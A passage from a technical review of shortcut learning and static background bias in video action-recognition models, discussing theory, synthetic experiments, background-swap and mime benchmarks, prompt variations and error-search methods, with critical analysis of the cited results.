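With a step size of 1, the scene weight comes within 10% of its plateau after about 30 steps. At the plateau, the model assigns a clip on a golf course a 95% probability of showing a golf swing, which matches the proportion in the training data, and the average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20. Each cue-aligned clip then pulls with a strength of only 0.05. The 50 cue-conflicting clips each pull with a strength of 0.95, but they are so few that the average over the whole dataset is 0.095, down from 0.5 at the start. The movement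 weight therefore grows at about a fifth of its original speed. The movement outweighs the scene after about 2,400 steps, and the model then labels the cue-conflicting clips correctly.

For nearly all of those steps, the model scores 95% on test clips from the same source, so a researcher who stopped training when test performance levelled off would keep the shortcut. If the training set had no cue-conflicting clips, even unlimited training would not help, because the scene and the movement would always agree and the scene would permanently supply 99% of the score.

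Researchers call this loss of learning signal gradient starvation. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2021 analysis by Pezeshki and colleagues in which minimising cross-entropy captures only some of the predictive features. A related term, simplicity bias, is the tendency to learn simple rules before complex ones. The 2023 paper also cites cases in which a model relied on a feature linearly related to the label, although a nonlinearly related feature was more predictive.

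### Predictivity and availability

The scene in the golf example is easier to extract than the movement but less reliable. Hermann and colleagues call ease of extraction "availability" and reliability "predictivity", and they varied the two separately. Each example in their synthetic data contains two hidden numbers, a "core" and a "shortcut". The sign of the core number matches the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matches it at most that often. They embedded both numbers in a list of 100 inputs and made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor than the core number.

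Some use of the shortcut can be statistically justified, as the weighing of scene against movement showed earlier. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data, and counted only the extra reliance on the shortcut as bias. When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied too much on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred the shortcut even though it was right less often than the core feature. Bias appeared, for example, when the shortcut was right 85% of the time and was 64 times as strong as the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased, and networks with nonlinear units were more biased than linear ones.

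Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in images. When they drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, an ordinary image network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour predicted the label less reliably. They then used Waterbirds, which shows land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The bird itself indicated the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive in the training data, accuracy on pictures whose background didn't match the bird fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on those pictures, so the background's influence depended partly on how prominent it was.

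Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for which of two features a network with one hidden layer is more sensitive to. It is the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is a value that rises with its predictivity. By this formula, a feature that is right 75% of the time outweighs one that is right 90% of the time if its amplification is more than about 1.9 times as large. The derivation assumes a very wide network, normally distributed features that vary little within each class, and a polynomial approximation of the network's behaviour, so we shouldn't expect the same threshold in a real model.

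The paper proves that a linear network has no such bias. This is consistent with the golf example, which also uses a linear model, because the proof concerns the function a network has learned by the end of training. The golf model also ends up following the movement, provided that some clips have conflicting cues. It favors the scene earlier in training because it learns that cue faster.

Predictivity and availability are harder to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the true label. A stronger imbalance may therefore make the cue both more predictive and quicker to learn.

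Backgrounds in video are probably highly available, because they fill much of every frame, whereas a movement may involve only a small part of it. Hermann and colleagues did not test this, because they used only lists of numbers and still images as inputs.

### Exceptions that a model can memorise

Once the golf model has learned the scene rule, each cue-conflicting clip produces a gradient 19 times as large as that of a cue-aligned clip. In a model with two weights, these larger gradients eventually make the model use the movement instead of the scene. A network with millions of weights can instead lower the loss on the 50 cue-conflicting clips by memorising details such as one person's shirt. The gradients from those clips then shrink, and the network keeps using the scene rule for all other clips.

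Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found this pattern in image classifiers trained on Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is much more common among women. They measured worst-group error, the highest error among the combinations of label and cue. They also gave the rare groups extra weight in the loss. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks large enough to fit every training picture had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. The large networks did worst on blond men, the smallest group, despite labelling every blond man in the training set correctly. Without the extra weight, networks of every size did badly on the worst group.

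Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by how many examples a network must memorise under each rule. Suppose blur or a bad camera angle makes the movement misleading in 10% of the golf clips. A large network that relies on the movement has to memorise 100 clips, while one that relies on the scene has to memorise only 50. If the movement is misleading in only 2% of clips, the network that relies on it has to memorise 20, which is fewer than the 50 for the scene. A large network should therefore favour the shortcut when few examples conflict with the cue and the cue is also less noisy than the evidence that defines the class.

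The simulations support this. Larger models did worse on the rare groups only when both conditions held, and did better than small models when the groups were the same size.

Sagawa and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for linear classifiers with many noise inputs, which the classifier can use to memorise examples. Training selects the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit the training set. That sum grows with the number of exceptions if the classifier follows the cue, but with the size of the whole dataset if it follows a noisy core feature. The proof gives a worst-group error of at least two thirds under extreme conditions, with at most one exception in 2,001 examples and at least 100 exceptions, so the training set must contain at least 200,100 examples. In the simulations, the effect already appeared with one exception in ten examples.

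This argument does not explain why a large network would rely on the cue over the motion when the motion is always easy to read. The main explanation must then be the order of learning, together with training that ends too soon or contains no exceptions. When the motion is often unclear, memorisation can make the shortcut permanent.

Relying on the shortcut may even improve ordinary test scores. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's dependence on a cue and its loss on test data from the same distribution as the training data. The proof is for regularised linear regression, which limits how directly it applies to video networks.

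### Does longer training remove the shortcut?

Since the golf model eventually switches to the movement, patience might seem to be a remedy. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, argue that networks do abandon shortcuts after a predictable delay if training uses the right amount of weight decay. Weight decay is a common setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Truong and Truong assume that a network needs larger weights to rely on a shortcut than to rely on the real features. Weight decay would then gradually push it away from the shortcut, after a delay proportional to

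log(V₁/V₂)/(ηλ),

where V₁ and V₂ are the sums of squared weights for the shortcut and for the real features, η is the step size and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Doubling λ should halve the delay. If λ is too small, the shortcut persists, and if it is too large, the network learns very little.

The assumption that the shortcut has larger weights conflicts with the proof by Sagawa and colleagues, in which the classifier that follows the cue has the smaller weights. It also conflicts with the golf example, where the scene needs a weight of about 3 to produce a probability of 95%, while the movement, whose input is ten times smaller, needs a weight of about 30. Weight decay would therefore favour the scene. Truong and Truong define the shortcut as the solution with larger weights, but later argue that training reaches it first because its weights are smaller.

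Their experiments give the theory mixed support. They added coloured borders to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, so that the colour matched the class in 95% of the training pictures, and then tested the networks on pictures without borders. Their main network's accuracy was 58% to 69% with weak weight decay, 55% to 58% with intermediate weight decay and 26% to 44% with strong weight decay. Weak weight decay gave the best results, although the theory predicts that the shortcut persists in that range. The delay also did not shrink in proportion to λ. A larger network, ResNet-18, performed best with intermediate weight decay, at 69.8% compared with 60.0% and 49.5% at the other two strengths, though these figures seem to come from single runs.

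On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group stayed between about 7% and 9% regardless of weight decay. On CelebA, it fell slightly as weight decay increased, from 89.1% to 87.0%. Truong and Truong's explanation is that the size of the weights does not cleanly separate the shortcut from the real features in these datasets. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new data. For now, their work is weak evidence that weight decay and longer training will remove a shortcut.

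Truong and Truong, like Sagawa's and Hermann's teams, did not use video. Two other groups have inserted a correlation into image sequences or video clips and observed what the models learned.

### A moving circle with a red cue

Varma and colleagues created models with known static biases to check their automated error search. Each training sequence shows a blue circle, 10 pixels wide, moving north, south, east or west across a black frame of 60 by 60 pixels, with a caption stating the direction. They added one of three static cues, mostly to the "south" sequences. The cue was a red background, a red square, or a red circle in place of the blue one.

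The models used CLIP, an image and text model already trained on captioned pictures. Varma and colleagues left its image and text encoders unchanged and trained only a few small layers on top. The image encoder processes each picture separately, so only these new layers could combine information from different pictures. The suite therefore shows what such layers learn from existing image features. A video network with all its weights trained on the same sequences might behave differently.

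They set the association between cue and direction at four levels of Cramér's V. The two middle columns of the table show each level as proportions, assuming that the four directions are equally common and every "south" sequence has the cue. The last column gives the number of models in the final suite.

| Cramér's V | Other sequences with the cue | Sequences with the cue that move south | Models kept |
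|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 21% | 62% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 12% | 73% | 12 |
| 0.9 | 5.5% | 86% | 38 |
| 0.95 | 2.6% | 93% | 50 |

Varma and colleagues kept a configuration only if it passed three tests. First, a model trained without the cue and given the whole sequence had to be at least 20 percentage points more accurate than a comparable model given a single picture, which confirms that the task needs motion evidence. Second, for at least one direction, the accuracy of the model trained with the cue had to differ by more than 20 points between single pictures with and without the cue. Third, that model's accuracy on whole sequences of the affected direction had to be more than 20 points lower when the cue was present.

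Varma and colleagues do not report how many models they trained at each level, so the last column does not show the rate at which models adopt the shortcut. They list three types of cue and sequences of 2, 3, 5 or 10 pictures, with the cue in anything from one picture to all of them. Running every combination would give 60 models per level, of which 1 passed the tests at 0.7 and 50 at 0.95, but they may not have run them all. No model in the suite has the cue in fewer than 20% of its pictures, so either every model trained with the cue in one picture out of ten failed the tests, or no such models were trained.

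If the levels did have equal numbers of attempts, the increase would be evidence that a stronger association produces more biased models. The check that the task needs motion uses data without any cue, so it should reject about as many configurations at each level. The increase would then have to come from the two tests of reliance on the cue.

The counts for each type of cue are also hard to interpret, because the number of attempts is again unknown. The suite contains 42 models with a biased background, 46 with the square and only 13 with the red circle. The red circle changes about 2% of the pixels, so its low count fits the idea that a less available cue is less likely to become a shortcut. But the square covers only about 6% of the picture and has slightly more models than the background, which covers about 98%, so size alone cannot explain the counts.

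The suite shows that an inserted correlation can produce large errors on other classes in a task that the same kind of model can learn from motion. All 101 models are much less accurate on one of the other three directions when the cue is present. Varma and colleagues selected the models for this drop in accuracy, so the suite cannot show how common it is.

Accuracy may also have dropped because a blue circle is harder for CLIP to locate on a red background than on a black one. None of the three tests checks whether the wrong answers were "south", or whether a model trained without the cue would also do worse on sequences that contain it.

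### Objects are easier to learn than verbs

Ahn and colleagues first used real clips from Something-Something to test whether objects are easier to learn than verbs when neither predicts the other. They chose ten verbs and ten objects for which the dataset contains all 100 pairs, and trained a video transformer from random initial weights on 2,555 clips. The model had one output for the verb and another for the object. It learned the objects faster and identified them more accurately than the verbs on 260 validation clips.

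The model had no earlier training on images and the dataset was balanced, so neither pretraining nor a strong association between verbs and objects can explain its head start on objects. But the result depends on the choice of verbs and objects. The verbs include similar actions, such as pushing something so that it moves slightly and pushing it so that it falls off the table. The objects include a ball, a book and a spoon, which look very different. Ten similar bottles and ten more distinct actions might have narrowed the gap or reversed it.

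In their second experiment, Ahn and colleagues used four verbs (moving something up, moving it down, pushing it from left to right and pushing it from right to left) and four objects (a book, a remote control, a glass and a bottle). Of the 16 possible pairs, the training set contained only the four on the diagonal of the grid, with 40 clips each, so each verb always appeared with its own object. In the invented layout below, a book always moves down and a bottle always moves from right to left.

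| | Book | Remote control | Glass | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving down | Training | New | New | New |
| Moving up | New | Training | New | New |
| Pushing left to right | New | New | Training | New |
| Pushing right to left | New | New | New | Training |

The test set had 25 new clips for each training pair and 30 for each of the 12 unseen combinations. Ahn and colleagues adapted CLIP to video and trained it on the 160 diagonal clips. On the unseen combinations, the model named most objects correctly, but its verb accuracy fell below 25%, the chance level for four verbs. A video transformer trained from random weights did the same. The failure therefore does not require pretraining, although pretraining may affect how severe it is.

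### Why below-chance accuracy matters

Accuracy on new combinations can drop because the clips are unfamiliar or harder to interpret, or because the model learned too little about the movements from 40 examples of each. These problems make a model's answers less informative, but a model with no information about the verb would still score about 25%. So would a model that always gave the same verb, because each verb accounts for a quarter of the unseen test clips. To score reliably below 25%, a model has to use information that points away from the correct answer.

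The object is that kind of information here. By construction, the verb paired with an object in training is wrong in every unseen combination, so a model that always gave that verb would score 100% on the diagonal pairs and 0% on the others.

Suppose a model gives the correct verb from the motion in a fraction m of the unseen clips, gives the object's old verb in a fraction s, and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy is

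m + (1 − m − s)/4.

This is below 25% only if s is more than three times m, so under this simple description, a score below 25% means that answers based on the object outnumber correct answers based on motion by more than three to one. A drop from, for example, 90% on the training pairs to 40% on new ones would not support that conclusion, because a model that read the motion correctly in 20% of clips and guessed in the rest would also score 40%.

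With 360 unseen test clips, random guessing would typically score within 2 or 3 percentage points of 25%, so a shortfall of one point, to 24%, would mean little. Ahn and colleagues plot accuracy over the course of training and do not discuss its statistical uncertainty. The similar result from random weights makes a chance fluctuation less likely.

The experiment also does not separate the object from the cues that accompany it. People hold a bottle differently from a book, so the model could be using the shape of the hand, which would still be a static cue linked to the wrong verb. Ahn and colleagues also trained the model to name the object, which forces it to extract object features that it can reuse to predict the verb. A model trained only on verbs might depend less on the object.

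### From near-perfect correlations to ordinary data

In the diagonal training set, "moving down" could mean the movement or the presence of a book, and both interpretations fit all 160 clips. The experiment shows which interpretation the model adopts when the data fit both equally well. Ordinary datasets usually contain some exceptions to the object rule. In the version of Something-Something that Ahn and colleagues use for their main tests, for example, opening is the most common verb for drawers but accounts for only 37% of the training clips that show a drawer.

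Truong and Truong varied how often the coloured border matched the class, keeping weight decay constant, and found that even a few mismatches can make a large difference.

| Training pictures with the matching border | Accuracy on pictures without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

Going from 50% to 80% lowered the network's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while going from 95% to 100% lowered it by 48.3 and reduced it to chance. The pictures are static and have no border, so the table does not show how often a wrong border would override the content. But if video models respond similarly, the diagonal experiment is the most extreme point on a steep curve. Most of the moving-circle models are also near that end, with 88 of the 101 at a Cramér's V of 0.9 or more.

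Shortcuts can also be stronger in ordinary data than any single association suggests. A red background is one cue, but a golf clip may contain a course, a club, a glove and a particular style of clothing. Each may be only a moderate guide to the class, but together they can predict it almost perfectly. The person may also be small or partly hidden, which makes their motion a less reliable cue than the motion of a circle on a plain background.

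We therefore cannot use artificial correlations to determine the rate of shortcut learning on a dataset such as Kinetics, or the level of imbalance at which it begins. Researchers could get closer to an answer by repeating the 4 by 4 experiment with the same 40 clips per verb but moving some of them off the diagonal, starting with one or two. Verb accuracy on the pairs that remain unseen would then show how many exceptions it takes for a model to start using the motion.

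## Altered test videos: what models answer when the cue is moved

Researchers can also find out what a trained model uses by changing its test clips. They keep the action but replace its surroundings, so that a clip shows one class's action in another class's setting. The model's answer should stay the same if it relies on the motion, but switch to the class that usually appears in the new setting if it relies on the surroundings.

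### One clip on several backgrounds

Chung and colleagues, who tested models on clips without people, also built HAT Action Swap, a set of clips with swapped backgrounds. In one example, a program cuts the moving person out of a clip from the Kinetics class "bending back" and pastes the figure into a snowmobiling clip whose own people it has painted over, as in the earlier test. The snowmobile can stay in the picture.

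The model picks one of the 400 Kinetics classes for each clip. If a clip shows a person bending back against a background from a snowmobiling video, the answer "bending back" counts towards swap human accuracy, the share of clips in which the model names the person's action, and "snowmobiling" counts towards swap background error, the share in which it names the background's class. Any other answer, such as "yoga", counts towards neither. When Chung and colleagues drew the backgrounds from random other classes, their 74 models named the person's action in 16.8% of clips on average and the background's class in 29.5%. The remaining 54% of answers were other classes.

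They also varied how well the new background suited the action. They used a scene-recognition network to measure how similar the usual scenes of any two classes are. "Similar" backgrounds came from the five nearest classes and "very different" ones from the 200 farthest. The table gives the results for SlowFast, a 3D convolutional network, with a 101-layer backbone. It scores 78.1% on the original validation clips.

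| Source of the background | Names the person's action | Names the background's class |
|---|---|---|
| Another clip of the same class | 69.6% | (same class) |
| A class with similar scenes | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| A random other class | 18.2% | 33.6% |
| A class with very different scenes | 15.4% | 40.0% |

A similar scene is still a cue for the correct class, so the higher accuracy on similar scenes doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognized the motion better in those videos.

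The two rates can also rise together. Pretraining the CSN network on 65 million web videos raised its swap human accuracy from 19.5% to 25.2%, but also raised its background error slightly, from 30.8% to 32.1%. Chung and colleagues suspect that such pretraining helps a model recognise image features in general, whether of the person or the scene. A gain in swap human accuracy therefore does not by itself show that static bias has fallen.

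### Still backgrounds and motionless people

HAT can't show whether a model recognises the pasted person by movement or by clothing. Li and colleagues, who distinguished foreground cues from background cues, built two further sets of clips to separate the effects of movement and clothing.

SCUBA clips put the moving foreground of a video on a still image, which is a photograph of a place, a computer-generated picture in an artistic style or a pattern of coloured stripes. For Kinetics, the foreground includes the most prominent objects as well as the person, so a violin is more likely to be kept than in HAT. SCUFO clips repeat a single frame of a SCUBA clip. They contain no motion, so a model that does well on them must be using the static foreground, such as clothing, an object or the person's posture.

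"Contrasted accuracy" combines the two by counting a clip only if the model is right on the SCUBA version and wrong on the matching SCUFO version. The table shows Kinetics results averaged over the three kinds of background. TSM and Swin-T are ordinary action classifiers, and the other three models had more extensive pretraining.

| Model | Original clips | SCUBA | SCUFO | Contrasted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
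| TSM | 71.1% | 37.4% | 17.2% | 22.8% |
| Swin-T | 74.0% | 41.7% | 18.2% | 25.9% |
| VideoMAE | 80.0% | 52.5% | 24.7% | 29.8% |
| X-CLIP | 84.1% | 56.1% | 33.5% | 25.3% |
| UniFormerV2 | 87.8% | 68.5% | 44.0% | 27.0% |

UniFormerV2 is much more accurate than Swin-T on videos with a new background, but its contrasted accuracy is only one point higher. For about 61% of the SCUBA clips it classified correctly, it was also correct on a frozen frame, compared with 38% for Swin-T. Much of the progress on SCUBA may therefore come from better recognition of still people and objects. Relying on still cues isn't always a fault, since posture alone is good evidence for some actions. Contrasted accuracy also excludes clips that a model could have solved from one frame, even if it used motion.

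Li and colleagues made a third set with a foreground cue for a wrong class, which the other two sets lack. They added a motionless person, cut from a clip of another class, to SCUBA clips with striped backgrounds. In one example, someone hits a golf ball next to a motionless tennis player. Swin-T's accuracy on Kinetics fell from 44.8% with stripes alone to 25.3% with the motionless person added.

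The next comparison used only the model's scores for the two actions present. Swin-T scored the motionless person's action higher in 27% of clips, and the figure was 18% for UCF101 and 15% for HMDB51. These percentages are hard to interpret on their own, because a model that followed the motion in 46% of clips and guessed between the two actions in the rest would also be wrong 27% of the time.

### Mimes

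A mimed action keeps the movement but mostly removes the usual objects and scenes. *Mimetics* (Weinzaepfel and Rogez, 2019) collects 713 mimed clips from YouTube, covering 50 of the Kinetics classes. Some show mime artists, and others show people playing games or joking with friends. The clips are trimmed but otherwise unedited, and the researchers made sure that a human observer could recognise the actions.

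A 3D convolutional network scored 74.5% on Kinetics but only 8.6% on Mimetics. A version given optical flow reached 11.8% on Mimetics, and a simple model built on pose-estimation features reached 14.2%. These models are old, but their errors are still informative. In one clip, someone mimes playing the piano on a cloth-covered console table. The network without optical flow labels it "massage back", probably because the table looks like a massage table. The optical-flow version classifies it correctly.

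Weinzaepfel and Rogez also noted for each clip whether any object or the scene was relevant to the action. The ordinary network correctly labelled 4.5% of the 584 clips in which neither was relevant. Judging by its overall figures, it correctly labelled about 26% of the other 129, so even partial context helped it considerably.

Mimed actions are also hard to recognize for reasons other than missing context. Mime artists exaggerate their movements, and the pose-based model scored 5.4% on them, compared with 17.8% on other people. That model receives little information about the scene, so the gap probably reflects unusual movement more than static bias. Many of the 400 classes, such as those for eating different foods, are also hard to tell apart without the object. When the researchers trained the pose-based model on only the 50 classes in Mimetics, its accuracy rose from 14.2% to 25.1%.

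### Classifiers, CLIP-type models and video language models

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) uses HAT and Mimetics to compare three kinds of model. The first is a video classifier, Slow-Only. The second includes CLIP and the newer SigLIP2, which received only the middle frame of each clip. The third is a video language model, InternVL3, tested with 8 billion and 78 billion parameters.

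Language models are hard to score on 400 classes, so Zhou and colleagues gave them five options: the person's action, the background's class and three other classes chosen at random. They tested the other models with both the five options and the full list. The "other classes" column below is 100% minus the two HAT rates.

| Model | Options | HAT: person's action | HAT: background's class | HAT: other classes | Mimetics |
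|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 400 | 11.7% | 26.2% | 62.1% | 6.3% |
| CLIP | 400 | 4.3% | 15.1% | 80.6% | 5.8% |
| SigLIP2 | 400 | 4.1% | 20.0% | 75.9% | 4.6% |
| Slow-Only | 5 | 35.8% | 55.4% | 8.8% | 57.6% |
| CLIP | 5 | 29.3% | 53.7% | 17.1% | 46.8% |
| SigLIP2 | 5 | 25.5% | 58.9% | 15.6% | 49.0% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 5 | 40.3% | 48.8% | 10.9% | 62.8% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion | 5 | 45.7% | 48.4% | 5.9% | 66.6% |

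Every model predicted the background's class more often than the person's action. With 400 options, CLIP predicted both less often than Slow-Only did, and four in five of its answers were some other class, so its lower rate of background answers doesn't mean it is less biased.

The video language models did best, although even the larger one still chose the background slightly more often than the person. Zhou and colleagues varied the size of InternVL3 and the number of frames separately. Larger models recognised the person's action more often but had almost the same background error. Using more frames improved both measures. Part of the advantage over CLIP and SigLIP2 may therefore come from seeing more than one frame.

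#### Which backgrounds mislead most

Zhou and colleagues also broke down CLIP's answers by the class the background came from. These are the five classes with the highest background error and the three with the lowest.

| Background's class | Names the person's action | Names the background's class |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting weather forecast | 3.6% | 89.1% |
| Decorating the Christmas tree | 4.6% | 75.4% |
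| Cutting pineapple | 0% | 70.4% |
| Ice skating | 0% | 69.4% |
| Cleaning toilet | 0% | 68.1% |
| Dancing ballet | 10.9% | 0% |
| Playing clarinet | 10.9% | 0% |
| Washing feet | 10.9% | 0% |

They conclude that bias is highest when a background is visually distinctive and consistently accompanies one action, as a weather map does. People play the clarinet in concert halls, at home and outdoors, so no single setting identifies that class. We would expect this pattern from co-occurrence imbalance.

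The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it by looking at the results, and they did not measure how distinctive each background was or how often it accompanied the action. Several of the worst cases also involve objects more than scenes. HAT leaves the pineapple, the tree and the toilet in the background, and each is part of its class's definition. A low error could also mean that CLIP doesn't recognise the class well. It was not trained on the Kinetics labels, and a model that rarely predicts "playing clarinet" for real clarinet clips would rarely predict it for their backgrounds.

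#### Giving the model a cut-out of the person

An obvious way to stop the background from misleading a model is to remove it. Zhou and colleagues trained Slow-Only from scratch on 24,668 clips from the 50 Mimetics classes and tested several ways of giving it a cut-out of the person. One version received only the person against a black background. The two-branch versions processed the full clip and the cut-out separately, then added or stacked their features. The weighted version computed a number α between −1 and 1 for each clip, then multiplied the features of the person's region by 1 + α and those of the background by 1 − α.

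They also trained each version a second time, adding for every training clip a copy that shows the person against an unrelated photograph. The arrows in the table lead from the original training to the training with these added copies.

| Version | Ordinary clips | HAT: person's action | HAT: background's class | Mimetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full clip | 49.9% → 46.6% | 9.6% → 14.7% | 23.4% → 14.4% | 6.9% → 10.2% |
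| Person only | 23.5% → 23.3% | 23.3% → 21.9% | 2.1% → 2.2% | 9.5% → 9.8% |
| Two branches, added | 52.2% → 39.7% | 12.8% → 24.3% | 20.4% → 7.7% | 7.9% → 9.1% |
| Two branches, stacked | 51.5% → 43.0% | 12.8% → 23.2% | 19.8% → 8.6% | 8.3% → 10.9% |
| Weighted | 52.0% → 23.9% | 12.8% → 22.5% | 19.6% → 1.9% | 7.9% → 10.1% |

Removing the background cut the background error to about 2%, chance level for 50 classes, but also halved accuracy on ordinary clips. The versions that received both inputs kept their accuracy on ordinary clips but reduced the background error by less than four points. Training did little to make them rely on the clean view of the person, because the background still predicted the class.

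The extra clips did make models that see the background rely on it less, but considerably lowered their scores on ordinary clips. The weighted version ended up with almost the same HAT and ordinary scores as the person-only model, so it probably learned to set α near 1 and discard the background. In Zhou and colleagues' own figures, the person-only model did slightly worse on HAT with the extra clips, although they write that the clips improved HAT results for every version. This is unsurprising, since changing the background makes little difference to a model that never sees it.

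#### Telling the model to ignore the background

Retraining a large language model is expensive, so Zhou and colleagues tried changing the question instead. They used GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from 2024, with the same five options.

| Question | Names the person's action | Names the background's class |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39.1% | 51.4% |
| Neutral, each option beginning "a video of a human" | 33.9% | 46.7% |
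| Look only at the person | 40.9% | 47.0% |
| Look only at the background | 35.8% | 53.0% |
| Best of 20 automatically written prompts | 46.7% | 41.6% |

Telling the model to look only at the background raised the background error by less than two points, so it was already answering in almost the same way without any instruction.

GPT-4.1 wrote the 20 automatic prompts one at a time, receiving the two scores for each before writing the next. The best one, which begins "Ignore where the video takes place", lowered the background error by 9.85 points. Although all 20 gave nearly the same instruction, ten left accuracy on the person's action at 39% to 41%, about the same as with the neutral question, while the other ten raised it to between 45% and 47%. This difference is hard to explain. All eight prompts that began with "Ignore" or "Disregard" were in the better group, but this may not hold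 for other models.

Zhou and colleagues' handwritten person-focused prompt reduced background error by 4.4 points, not the 4.75 they credit it with. The 4.75-point reduction came from the prompt with the longer options, which also lowered accuracy on the person's action by 5.2 points.

### Could the editing itself cause the errors?

A pasted person may have rough edges or the wrong lighting, and may be too large for the scene. Someone doing a backbend beside a snowmobile is also unlike anything in the training data. Accuracy could fall for these reasons even if the model had never linked snow with snowmobiling.

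Some of the drop on SCUBA clips probably comes from the strangeness of the images. On HMDB51, TSM scored 45.1% on SCUBA clips with photographs as backgrounds and 26.8% on those with stripes. Stripes are not the usual setting of any class, so the shortcut doesn't explain why they are harder. For Swin-T on UCF101, stripes were easier than photographs, at 54.9% compared with 37.6%. A low SCUBA score therefore reflects both the loss of a helpful background and the effect of strange images, which varies by model.

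#### Errors that follow the background

The models' wrong answers are much better evidence of reliance on the background than the drop in accuracy, which editing could cause just by making clips harder to recognise. The 74 models in HAT predicted the new background's class in 29.5% of clips, compared with about 0.2% if their wrong answers had been spread evenly over the 399 wrong classes. Models favour some classes when their predictions are uncertain, but this cannot explain the result, because the program chose the background classes at random.

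The five-option test allows a similar comparison. The larger InternVL3 model chose the background's class in 48.4% of clips and the three unrelated classes in 5.9% combined, or about 2% each. General confusion should have made the model choose all four wrong options more often.

HAT also includes clips in which the person is pasted onto a background from another clip of the same class, which requires the same editing as a random background. SlowFast scored 69.6% on these clips and 18.2% on those with random backgrounds, so most of the loss comes from the choice of background. This control is imperfect because SlowFast also scored 56.1% on clips with no person at all. A same-class background could therefore have kept accuracy high even if pasting had made the person unrecognisable.

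#### Can models still read the pasted person?

When a model's wrong answers match the background, they show that it uses the background, but not that it ignores motion it can see clearly. If the editing made the movement hard to see, guessing from the scene would be reasonable, as it is when the person is hidden.

Li and colleagues checked whether people could still recognise the actions in SCUBA. Crowd workers confirmed the labelled action in 96% of the clips from UCF101, 86% from HMDB51 and 85% from Kinetics. The workers only had to say whether the moving parts showed a named action, which is easier than choosing among 400 classes. But half of the edited clips came with wrong labels, and the researchers rejected workers who accepted too many of them.

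Zhou and colleagues' person-only model offers a check on whether pasting made the person's action harder for a model to recognize, though they do not present it as one. The model scored 23.5% on ordinary clips and 23.3% on HAT clips. If pasting had badly damaged the person's image, its accuracy on HAT should have been lower. However, HAT uses only clips in which the person fills between 5% and 50% of every frame. These clips may be easier, which could hide some damage.

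*Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (Cho, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used motion capture of actors to animate a 3D character, which avoided the need to cut people out of videos. The same 86 animations were placed on a blank background, a matching picture (such as a basketball court for a basketball shot) or a conflicting one (such as a living room). The table gives the results with four answer options, where guessing would score 25%.

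| | Blank | Matching | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 7 billion | 39.5% | 68.6% | 32.6% |
| Phi 3.5 | 29.1% | 73.3% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 41.9% | 66.3% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.3% | 68.6% | 37.2% |
| People | 99.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% |

The character and its movements are identical in all three columns, and both kinds of picture require the same editing. Editing artefacts therefore cannot easily explain why the models score about 30 to 40 points higher with a matching picture than with a conflicting one. The pictures had almost no effect on people.

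Most of that difference comes from matching pictures raising scores. Conflicting pictures lowered most models' scores by only a few points compared with a blank background, and Phi 3.5 improved slightly. The format may hide some of the harm, because the wrong options were actions chosen at random from the other mimes, so the action that a picture suggested was often not among the options.

These models also had trouble recognizing the movements. Cho and colleagues read the descriptions that Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote before answering and attributed 80% of its failures to incorrect observations of the gestures. A model that can't recognize a gesture has little besides the background to base its answer on, so static bias and poor motion recognition are hard to separate in these models. The prompt experiment suggests that both play a part. Rewording the question led GPT-4o mini to name the person's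 action in up to 7.6% more of the same clips, so it must have been able to recognize the movement in some of them, though perhaps not in the rest.

#### Comparison with unedited clips

Results on edited clips partly carry over to real ones. Chung and colleagues found that models with higher swap human accuracy tended to do better on Mimetics, which contains no pasted people. Training on clips with swapped backgrounds also raised the ordinary Slow-Only model's accuracy on Mimetics from 6.9% to 10.2%, so the model had learned more than how to spot cut-out edges.

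The drop in accuracy was smaller on real videos of unusual scenes. Li and colleagues also tested their models on ARAS, a set of real videos of Kinetics actions in rare scenes. Swin-T scored 60.2% there, about 14 points below its score on ordinary Kinetics clips, but it lost 32 points on SCUBA. UniFormerV2 lost 6 points on ARAS and 19 on SCUBA. The gap doesn't measure the effect of editing artefacts alone, because the clips differ in other ways and a rare scene may still contain the usual object. Still, it suggests that edited clips exaggerate how much accuracy a model would lose in an unusual real setting.

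## Unaltered videos: finding the errors of pretrained models

Editing a clip tests only the cues that researchers thought to change. Searching through a model's errors on ordinary videos can reveal other cues, such as the trees that accompany VideoCLIP-XL's errors on "swinging on something". But in ordinary videos, other things may change along with the cue, so it is harder to tell what causes an error.

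### How TROVE searches for cues

TROVE, the method Varma and colleagues used to find the trees, needs a trained model and clips labelled with their classes, but it doesn't need labels for the cues.

The program splits each clip into frames and repeats each frame to make a motionless sequence as long as the original clip. The model's encoder turns each sequence into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar vectors. For example, one cluster might contain frames with trees and another frames with babies. For Kinetics-400, the program tries between 800 and 2,000 clusters and keeps the number that separates the frames best.

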